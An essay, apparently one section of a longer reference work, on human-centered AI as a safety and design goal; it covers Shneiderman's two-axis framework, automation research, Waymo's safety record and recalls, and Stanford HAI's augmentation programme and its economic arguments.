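# Human-centered AI as a safety goal: the programmes of Ben Shneiderman and Fei-Fei Li

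## Automation, tools and agents before 2018

Human-centered artificial intelligence is the view that AI should extend what people can do and leave them responsible for the result. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make finer cuts, but the surgeon still decides where to cut and is responsible for the operation. Two programmes made the view prominent. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has studied user interfaces since the 1970s, developed it into a framework for designing systems with both high human control and high automation. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI to advance it. By then engineers and psychologists had argued for decades about what happens to people when machines take over parts of their work.

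In AI safety, an alignment target specifies what developers should build an AI system to be or do, as distinct from how to get it there. Most proposed targets describe the machine's goals, such as following its user's instructions, satisfying people's preferences, or acting on certain moral principles. Human-centered AI describes an arrangement of person and machine: who sets the aim, who can see what the machine is doing, who can stop it, and who answers for the outcome. A system with admirable goals would fail this test if the people around it could no longer follow or change what it did. A digital camera passes even though it has no goals in any meaningful sense. Calling this an alignment target is an interpretation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) presents it as design advice for making "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy" applications that raise human performance.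 But because the advice tells developers what to build, it competes with other alignment targets.

A tool here means a system that a person directs towards their own ends. It can do much of the work itself, as when a camera sets focus and exposure but a person points it and presses the button. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out the steps itself. Automation is the degree to which the machine does the work without step-by-step human action, and human control is the degree to which people can state what they want, see what the system is doing, and change or stop it. By these definitions, more automation need not mean less human control, but the best-known scale in the field treated the two as a single dimension.

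### Levels of automation

The ten-level scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which examined how the operator's role in remotely controlling undersea vehicles changes with the degree of automation. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) give a later wording in the textbook chapter *Automation*, in which the computer at level 1 offers no assistance and the person makes every decision. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

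The scale uses one number for both how much work the machine does and how much the person can control or know about it. The machine does the same work at levels 5 and 6, but the person's silence counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. From level 7 to level 10 the machine does all the work, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. The list has no obvious place for a machine that does everything while its user can watch each step and stop it at any moment. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme by giving separate levels to four stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting), so that a cockpit system might collect data automatically but only recommend a manoeuvre. This describes real systems better, though each stage is still rated on a single scale from manual to automatic.

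The car industry adopted the same kind of scale. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard first issued in 2014 by SAE, the vehicle engineers' association, runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) through driver assistance and partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5 (full automation). The levels depend on the roles of the human user and the driving system, and the human role shrinks as the level rises. The assumption that more automation means a smaller human role also shows in what the standard excludes. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it steps in only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car can therefore stay at the same level after gaining a valuable automatic function that doesn't reduce the driver's control.

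The makers of both scales claimed less for them than many of their users did. SAE describes its levels as a classification that imposes no requirements, and Sheridan said in 2018 that his were never "a prescription for designing automation" (Canellas and Haga, 2020, *Unsafe At Any Level*). Shneiderman complains that designers came to think they had to pick a point on the line and that progress meant moving along it. In lecture slides also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2019) traced the line to the 1986 first edition of his own textbook, which set human control at one end and computer automation at the other.

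### The ironies of automation

The scales give little information about how well people perform the role each level leaves them. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on process plants and flight decks, is the classic treatment of that question. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not automate. They must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both duties harder.

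Operators struggle to monitor automated systems because human attention is limited. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if engineers installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement the computer was meant to replace.

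Operators who rarely control a process by hand can struggle to take over from automation because they lack practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has spent years only watching may have become a novice again. Operators who only watch also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this. A takeover also requires more skill than ordinary operation, since it usually means that something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The most reliable systems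 might therefore require the most training, because their operators intervene least often.

Bainbridge recommends regular hands-on control or simulator practice, systems that fail obviously, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. She does not oppose automation, and for failures too fast for any human response she recommends reliable automatic protection. She argues that if engineers cannot provide it and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the machine. The paper draws on other people's studies and on observation of plants, so it does not measure how often such failures occur. It does establish that formal control differs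 from effective control, since a person may have the authority to intervene but lack the attention, knowledge or skill to do it.

Canellas and Haga apply the argument to Level 2 of the driving scale, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and must take over at once when necessary. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who has never seen the instructions, may have to finish the job without warning, and will bear all the blame if it fails. Their main example is Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla maintained that the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga answer that research had long predicted such inattention, which makes it a foreseeable result of the design. The SAE standard does not help settle this dispute, because it defines roles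 by what the design expects, so a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver.

### Direct manipulation and the debate of 1997

Shneiderman's own answer to the problem of control came from office and library software, where the stakes were lower. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for a style that successful programs already shared. Users see the objects they are working with, point at them, and act in quick, small, reversible steps whose results appear at once. For example, they drag a file into a folder instead of typing a command to move it. His laboratory's FilmFinder showed some 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity, and updated the display within a tenth of a second as the user dragged sliders for length or category. Users of such programs learn what each control does by trying it, and can undo mistakes.

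Pattie Maes, who led the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, thought that this style was reaching its limits. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records her debates with Shneiderman at two conferences that year. Maes described a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. Most of her examples made suggestions. One looked ahead through web links for pages the user might like, and another recommended films. Kasbah was closer to an agent in the present sense. A user could tell it to sell a second-hand CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9, and it would negotiate with buyers or their agents.

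Maes's best argument was that people who have too much to do must delegate, however good their tools are. The web was vast, disorderly and always changing, its new users had no training, and adding more sliders would not let anyone manage it all. People also delegate jobs they do not want to do. Maes said that she would leave her car's engine to a mechanic even if the car came with a perfect interface for repairing it. She granted that an owner who always calls a mechanic never learns about cars, but saw no harm in that as long as a mechanic is always available. That condition fails for Bainbridge's operators, because they are the people everyone else calls.

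Shneiderman's first argument relied on human visual perception. He showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and the number of days they had waited for a decision on treatment. Some odd lines looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a group brought in on the same day, in the same county, on the same narcotics charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. That argument depended on the software of the day and is weaker now. So is his forecast that neither speech nor human-like interfaces would become a general way of using computers.

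Shneiderman's argument from responsibility has lasted better. He held that people can be responsible for what a system does only if they can predict it, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages everyone to treat the computer as responsible. Asked about cockpits and control rooms, he said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could help them. Maes replied to the same question that she worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as a badly chosen web page, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Her 1997 case for delegating to agents therefore did not cover dangerous work.

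Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the debate's title suggests. Maes said that an agent needs a good interface beneath it, that users must be able to understand and bypass it, and that the most successful agents were nearly invisible, with no cartoon character on the screen. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming adaptive algorithms below the surface, as in a car engine, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. He also favoured more automation wherever it preserved people's control and responsibility, an idea that became the core of his later framework. Hornbæk and colleagues see mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the software can take the lead, as the outcome of this agreement.

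Maes and Shneiderman still differed on responsibility. Maes accepted that people should answer for their agents but did not see why agents posed a special problem, compared with software in general. At the second debate, a colleague photographed the two speakers with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had offered as an example of an agent. Almost all the photographs were useless because the camera had focused on a poster behind them. Shneiderman held the photographer responsible, along with himself for giving no instructions and possibly the manufacturer for a design with poor feedback. He assigned no responsibility to the camera, though he and Maes could not agree on whether it was a tool or an agent.

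The choice between the two is older than the personal computer. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect". While the field of artificial intelligence aimed at machines that could do what human minds do, Engelbart wanted people to become better at understanding and solving complex problems. He took the person, together with tools, language, methods and training, as the system to improve. Augmentation in this sense means using a machine to increase what a person can do, rather than to do the job in the person's place. In his 2019 slides, Shneiderman stated his aim in nearly the same terms, to "Amplify, Augment, Enhance & Empower People", and Li also built the Stanford programme around the word "augmentation".

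## Shneiderman's framework, 2019 to 2022: high control with high automation

Shneiderman's framework replaces the single line from human control to automation with two axes. In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman plots human control on the vertical axis and computer automation on the horizontal axis, so a design can score high on both. Shneiderman expanded the paper into a book, *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, February 2022), which adds design metaphors and a governance scheme.

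### The two-dimensional grid

The lower left of the square, with little control and little automation, holds clocks, mousetraps and land mines. The upper left holds activities that people want to master themselves, such as playing the piano, riding a bicycle or baking. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers belong in the lower right because they must act before a person could intervene.

Machines in the upper right do much of the work while a person directs them. A phone camera, for example, previews the picture, and if it has focused on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user can tap the friend on the screen to refocus.

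Shneiderman writes that the upper right is "often, but not always" the goal. It suits complex, poorly understood tasks done in changing conditions. Predictable tasks, such as changing gear in a car, can go in the lower right. The boundary moves over time, because engineers can safely give the machine more of the job once they standardise its surroundings, as they do with an elevator shaft. Designs in the lower right need extensive testing and monitoring in use, since nobody will be there to correct them, but "effective and proven designs" can then run with less human supervision. This provision is important for driverless cars.

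Two danger zones lie at the edges of the square. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software meant to prevent stalls relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. "Excessive automation" seems to me an odd label for this case.

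The software did one narrow job, but the pilots lacked knowledge of it and a way to switch it off, which counts as too little human control on Shneiderman's own axes.

Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have blocked. Aircraft makers therefore fit interlocks that keep a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. Train control systems stop drivers from speeding through curves, and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. These safeguards all limit what the user can do, so the framework does not treat more human control as always better.

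### One pain pump, four designs

Shneiderman illustrates all four quadrants with one product, a device that relieves patients' pain after surgery or in a hospice. The simplest version, in the lower left, is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine. The lower-right version adds only automation. It is a pump that sets the dose based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, but the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels.

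The upper-left pump adds only control, through a trigger that the patient squeezes for more medication. To prevent overdoses, it gives no further doses during a lockout period of 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. The upper-right pump keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to fit the dose to the patient and the disease, while still preventing overdoses. It also provides an explanation of why limits matter to patients. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, review the records and collect data for the next model.

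The example makes a good case for combining human control with automation, because only the patient knows how bad the pain is, and the machine can weigh medical variables that the patient cannot. But the patient does not clearly have more control over the pump in the upper-right quadrant than over the simpler one with a trigger. Software now chooses the size of the dose, and some of the added human control belongs to the hospital staff who oversee the result.

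For the interface itself, Shneiderman offers six rules, which he calls the Prometheus Principles after the figure in Greek myth who gave people fire:

- consistent interfaces, so that users can form, express and revise what they intend
- a continuous display of the objects and actions that matter
- rapid, incremental and reversible actions
- feedback that acknowledges each action
- progress indicators
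- reports that confirm completion

Much of this is direct manipulation carried over to automated machines. An elevator follows most of the rules. The button lights up, the floor display shows progress, and a tone and an opening door announce arrival. Making actions reversible is harder where lives are at stake. After a stock market flash crash, managers with good logs can often repair the damage, but nobody can take back a dose of morphine, so the pump needs a lockout as well as a good display.

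### Supertools instead of teammates

The book contrasts two goals of AI research. The science goal is to build machines that match human abilities, and the innovation goal is to build useful products. Shneiderman values both but thinks designers go wrong when they apply ideas from the science goal to the innovation goal. He develops this point through four pairs of metaphors, which are set out in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022). The examples below come from Shneiderman's lecture slides, *Human-Centered AI* (2021).

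| Metaphor from the science goal | Metaphor Shneiderman prefers | Examples of the preferred kind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent, software that thinks like a person | Supertool, powerful automation that a person directs | Spelling correction, camera controls, the Bloomberg terminal for financial data |
| Teammate, a machine that cooperates as a colleague would | Tele-bot, a machine that people operate, often remotely | NASA's Mars rovers, the da Vinci surgical system |
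| Assured autonomy, a machine whose makers vouch for its independent action | Control centre, where people monitor automation and intervene | Hospital monitoring rooms |
| Social robot, with a human-like appearance or manner | Active appliance, which does a household or medical job without posing as a person | Thermostats, dishwashers, robot vacuum cleaners, pacemakers |

Shneiderman's main objection to the "teammate" picture is about responsibility, the same argument he made against Maes in 1997. Human teammates can share the blame for a failure, but according to the slides, "only humans are liable, legally and morally". In a 2021 article, he replaces the usual phrase "human in the loop" with "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", meaning that people should work with other people and computers should support them.

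A second objection is that designers who model computers on human colleagues may waste the machines' huge databases, superhuman sensors and powerful motors. The commercial record of the time gave this some support. A largely hostile review in The New Atlantis counts the discussion of metaphors among the book's best parts, and notes that Honda retired its humanoid robot Asimo in 2018, while a robot-staffed hotel in Nagasaki had to hire more people to handle complaints. These failures are evidence against the robots of that decade, but weaker evidence about whether a much more capable machine could work well as a teammate.

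Angelique Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, disagrees with Shneiderman's preference for supertools over robots in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a 2022 review in Issues in Science and Technology. She argues that some jobs need a physical machine that can do what human bodies cannot, such as the da Vinci system, which lets surgeons work through smaller incisions. But Shneiderman does not object to robotic bodies as such. He counts da Vinci as a tele-bot, and his slides quote its maker's statement that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the operation. Taylor's more practical worry is that Shneiderman's approach takes time and a range of specialists that many organisations do not have.

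### Four layers of governance

The book proposes four layers of governance around the design team, because good interfaces cannot ensure responsibility if nobody investigates failures. Killoran and Park (2024), in *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, list the layers as software engineering teams, organisations that maintain a culture of safety, independent oversight within each industry, and government regulation. Shneiderman described only three levels in a 2020 paper, the last being industry-wide certification.

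At the team level, Shneiderman wants every robot to have something like a flight data recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. He also wants teams to test for bias and build interfaces that people can explore before a decision, which may reduce the need to explain it afterwards. Managers, in his framework, should invite reports of near misses and fund safety work. Auditors, insurers and professional bodies check the organisation from outside, and regulators can enforce requirements that these bodies have no power to impose.

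The reviewer in *The New Atlantis* finds this bureaucratic and asks who will check the "bias testing leader" whom Shneiderman wants each team to appoint. Shneiderman's answer is the outer layers, though they do not settle what "fairness" means, which the reviewer also asks. HFES complains more mildly that some chapters, such as those on accident investigation, have little to do with AI in particular. That is arguably a strength, since aviation has already tried these methods.

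### Measuring control, and asking whose it is

Shneiderman concedes that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, the same machine can be placed in different parts of the grid. In his paper, he uses elevators both to illustrate high control with high automation and to show how standardised surroundings allow greater computer control. He lists pacemakers there among devices with little human control, but in the later slides they appear as active appliances, one of the preferred metaphors. Taylor places the da Vinci surgical robot at high control and low automation, while Shneiderman cites surgical robots as an example of automation that gives people finer control.

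The book also proposes a scale for trustworthiness, but Killoran and Park doubt it will be useful. Its items include "fairness was tested", and they fear that companies could use a good score to excuse a lack of real testing. They would rather give developers incentives to test systems before release. Human control looks easier to measure than fairness or dignity. An experimenter could time how long operators take to notice a fault and count how often they stop the machine before it does harm.

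Such tests would have to continue after a product's launch, because a design can drift downwards on the grid without any change to the machine as its users lose vigilance and skill. The 2020 paper leaves these problems, which Bainbridge identified, as "difficult questions". The pain pump largely avoids them, because pain alerts the patient and squeezing a trigger takes little skill. A driver supervising a nearly automatic car has no such prompt to stay alert and needs more skill to take over.

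Cars also raise the question of who holds control. Shneiderman wants "safety-first cars" that improve step by step, starting with aids such as collision avoidance. He expects drivers eventually to need less control, as regional centres modelled on air traffic control take on more supervision. The book adds that police, fire and ambulance crews might have the power to control nearby cars in an emergency. The New Atlantis objects that this makes the driver secondary to regional operators and the police, who are not the humans readers expect to be at the centre.

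One possible reply, based on Shneiderman's text, is that the centres he describes manage traffic flow, track near misses and adjust speeds for the weather, which is less control than steering each car. He compares the emergency power to the keys firefighters use to take over elevators, and few passengers regard those keys as a loss of freedom. His governance scheme would also record each use of the power and let outsiders review the record.

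This reply supports the proposal better than it supports the grid. The power to take over a moving car can be abused more seriously than an elevator key, and the single axis of "human control" does not distinguish a driver's control from a police officer's. The hospital's pain pumps showed the same ambiguity. To use the grid carefully, a designer would have to draw a separate one for each person involved.

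### Driverless taxis as a test

The 2020 paper places cars on the grid at three dates. Cars of 1980 had modest automation and high human control, and the self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation but inadequate human control. The goal for 2040 is a car with high levels of both. Shneiderman thought the popular vision of passengers reading or sleeping while the car drove them safely might overstate what was possible in the next decade. In the 2021 article, he wrote that adequate safety would require interfaces that give people "meaningful human control".

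Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars operate at Level 4 of the SAE scale, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. The best independent evidence on their safety is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

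The overall figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the researchers had to judge which incidents a person would have reported. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) adds that 31 of the incidents involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so fewer people could have been injured.

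Waymo's own data cover far more driving, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% lower, though Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to assess deaths separately. The human figures are for passenger vehicles in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. The injury figure counts anyone hurt in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo, and airbag deployments were lower by a similar amount, so empty cars are unlikely to explain the gap.

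The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into eleven types. In the newer data, the difference is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

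An average human driver may be drunk, tired or in an old car, so a fairer comparison for Shneiderman's purposes would be with a person driving a modern car with good safety features. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims that comes close to this comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The human-driven cars reflected years of incremental safety improvements, though they were not the safety-first cars Shneiderman had in mind for 2040.

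The driverless design also avoids the problem of keeping drivers alert, which IIHS notes in cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision. Collision avoidance doesn't cause this problem while the driver is still driving, but lane following combined with automatic speed control can. This makes Shneiderman's gradual route to the 2040 car riskier than it looks.

### Closed lanes and police signals

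The record is less favourable in the special cases that Shneiderman listed in 2020, which included construction zones and directions from police. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

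California's motor vehicle department had barred the cars from state freeways days earlier, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that one car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that federal regulators were meanwhile investigating whether a 2025 recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses illegally. Waymo's favourable crash comparison excludes freeways, so it cannot offset the cars' failures on them.

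People still help from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They work from centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and the company says they advise the cars without steering them. Only a response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies and found that their operators' qualifications and response times varied widely.

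This only partly resembles Shneiderman's control centre, which would watch for trouble itself. Here, the car's software contacts an agent when it meets a situation it cannot interpret. That does little good if the software misreads a closed lane as an open one, because it then will not make the call.

The crash record on ordinary city streets counts against his specific claims about cars. Passengers can already read or sleep on the way to their destination, well within the decade in which he doubted this would happen, and the cars reached low crash rates without giving passengers control over the driving. The broader framework is still consistent with this result, since it allows proven designs to run with less supervision. But unless designers say in advance what counts as proof, they can move any automation that turns out well into the lower right of the grid, so no result can show that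 the framework is wrong.

Crash rates over many miles, compared with those of a suitable group of human drivers, would be a reasonable standard of proof. By that standard, the evidence justifies placing Waymo's cars in the lower right of Shneiderman's grid on surface streets in the cities studied, but not yet on freeways. Applying the standard depends on the outer layers of governance, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because the company voluntarily discloses its mileage, and it could not do so for Waymo's competitors.

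## Fei-Fei Li's augmentation programme and Stanford HAI, 2018 to 2026

Li's programme began in the summer of 2016, when she complained to John Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then Stanford's provost, that nearly everyone shaping AI came from mathematics, computer science or engineering. Few were women, and few were historians, philosophers or behavioural scientists. Li had made her name with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped to start modern deep learning. She then spent a sabbatical as Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, where she saw how much companies were investing and became more convinced that Stanford needed an institute. HAI opened in March 2019 with Li and Etchemendy as co-directors.

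### Three principles

Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), the launch statement by Li and Etchemendy, gives three principles, whose key words match the institute's initials:

- Human impact: researchers must study and forecast what AI does to people, and guide its development accordingly.
- Augment: applications should augment human capabilities, not replace humans.
- Intelligence: researchers must develop intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence".

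The wording has changed over the years. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), Li and Etchemendy wrote that AI should "enhance our humanity, not diminish or replace it". Almost any maker of a useful product could accept that. The phrase "not replace humans" is stricter, because it gives a reason to reject a product that works well. The third principle has become weaker. In 2018 it was that AI had to take on more of the versatility and depth of the human intellect to serve people better. Stanford HAI now asks on its website that AI be "inspired by human intelligence", a phrase it had also used for its opening symposium.

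None of these versions explains how to tell augmentation from replacement. Software that lets one nurse watch twenty patients augments that nurse and may replace several others. In practice, the principles guide what the institute funds and teaches. The most concrete mechanism is the Ethics and Society Review, which HAI introduced for its research grants in 2021. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and must complete the review before receiving the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that the first year had 41 proposals, and that 58% of the researchers surveyed afterwards felt the review had influenced their project's design. Those are the researchers' own impressions, but the review does require applicants to consider harm while they can still change the project.

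### Rings of responsibility

Li later gave the first principle more structure in an interview with Sara Frueh (2024), *AI is a tool, and its values are human values*. She said that human-centered development starts from recognising AI as a tool. Tools have no values of their own, so the people who develop and govern them are responsible for their effects. She described those effects as concentric rings. For an individual, AI can support or damage dignity, work and creativity. It can help a community or worsen its biases. For society, it can speed up the search for cures, but it can also spread disinformation or cause painful changes in the labour market. Li believes in higher productivity but warned that it "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity".

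Li's favourite application is health care, partly because she has spent three decades looking after ill parents. An AI system could detect that a patient has fallen and alert a nurse, or monitor laboratory results for changes. Augmentation is easy to justify here because nurses are scarce and nobody now watches every patient all day.

The claim that AI is a tool is persuasive about responsibility but less convincing about how AI systems behave, because training can produce behaviour that no developer chose. Li told Frueh that her worries about the future are about people: their irresponsibility, their distortions of what the technology is, and the unfair role of money and power. These worries leave out accidents in which everyone acts responsibly and the system still does something nobody intended.

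James Landay, a Stanford specialist in human-computer interaction and another of HAI's founders, based a design method on similar rings. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) describes his three levels: user, community and society. For a self-driving car, designers would first consider what the person inside needs to see on the console, then how the car affects cyclists and pedestrians, and finally what it does to the city. Landay cited a Texas study predicting that such cars would worsen congestion as people moved further from work, and asked whether the money should go to public transport instead. A city cannot answer that question from Waymo's crash rates or Shneiderman's grid. The grid helps a designer decide how to build a car, but not whether a city should have more of them.

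### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who runs HAI's Digital Economy Lab, makes Stanford's economic argument for augmentation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine's intelligence by asking whether it could pass for a person. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers who aim for human likeness will build machines that replace workers, even though machines that do what people cannot would be worth more.

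The argument depends on bargaining power. If a machine lets a worker do something new, the employer still needs the worker, who can insist on a share of the gains. An employer can do without a worker whose existing job a machine can do, and more of the gains then go to the machine's owner. A fully automated economy could still redistribute its wealth, but the recipients would have nothing to withhold if the owners later decided to give them less. The "trap" is this state, in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

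Knowledge matters here as much as labour. No one person can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized company, so firms have had to rely on many people, each of whom has had some say. A company cannot buy the knowledge in an employee's head outright, but once a machine holds that knowledge, the company can own it, copy it and concentrate it in one place.

Brynjolfsson uses history to support his preference for augmentation. He argues that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820 largely because tools such as bulldozers made an hour of work more valuable. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He also imagines that if the ancient Greeks had automated every job of their day, from herding sheep to bloodletting, they would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pots but no modern medicine.

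Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why companies often don't choose augmentation, even if it is worth more. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the business, and labour is usually their largest cost. American tax law favours income from capital over income from work. Employers do not pay for the harm that lost jobs do to families and towns.

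Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the most serious reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argue that automating one person's skill can augment many others. London's taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which let other drivers compete with them. Similarly, a machine that diagnoses disease might take work from doctors and let nurses do more. A developer who set out to imitate an expert could therefore raise the wages of many lower-paid workers.

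This reply refutes any simple rule that imitation hurts workers and augmentation helps them. It is weaker against the argument about power. The new drivers gained work, but they often depend on a company that sets the fares and owns the software, whereas the old drivers had a skill that nobody could take away. The reply also assumes that some valuable part of the job, such as the driving itself, will remain for people, but Waymo has now automated driving too.

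Brynjolfsson wrote that automating an entire job was "often brutally difficult", and his earlier research had found no occupation out of 950 in which machine learning could do every task. This is much less reassuring now, because the research predates today's language models and agents. As whole jobs become easier to automate, his warning about bargaining power becomes more pressing, and his hope that companies will find augmentation more profitable becomes harder to rely on.

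### What workers want to hand over

Brynjolfsson also contributed to a survey that asked workers where they wanted automation. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, collected answers from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks, such as analysing a borrower's financial statements, each rating only tasks they knew from their own job. A group of 52 AI researchers and practitioners judged how well agents of the time could do the same tasks.

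Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, even though the survey had first prompted workers to think about job security and how much they enjoyed the work. The enthusiasm was mild, as only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more. The most common reason for favouring automation, given in 69% of such answers, was to free time for more valuable work, which assumes that the worker keeps the job. Even if each worker wants to hand over a tedious task, workers as a group may lose bargaining power once they all do.

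The study's Human Agency Scale measures how much a task needs a person:

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None: the agent does the whole task |
| H2 | Minimal input improves the result |
| H3 | Equal partnership, which does better than either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The agent cannot work without continuous human involvement |

H3 was the most common choice in 45.2% of occupations, and workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues call these answers "desired" levels, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker could choose H3 because they doubted the software, without wanting more control. Such doubt was common among the 28% of workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI in spoken interviews. Of these,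 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, and 23% mentioned losing their job.

When the researchers matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a large start-up investor, to the tasks they served, 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate. This fits Brynjolfsson's claim that investors put too much into automation, though customers may still want some of those tasks done faster. The expert ratings are also out of date. As agents improve, tasks move from the zones the study labels "R&D Opportunity" and "Low Priority" into "Green Light", where workers want automation, and "Red Light", where they do not and conflict is likely.

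The sample is also limited. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and two online work platforms, whose users may be unusually comfortable with software, and they required only ten respondents to include an occupation. The results are better evidence that people's wishes differ by task than of the exact share of work Americans would give up.

### Policy: public computing and SB 1047

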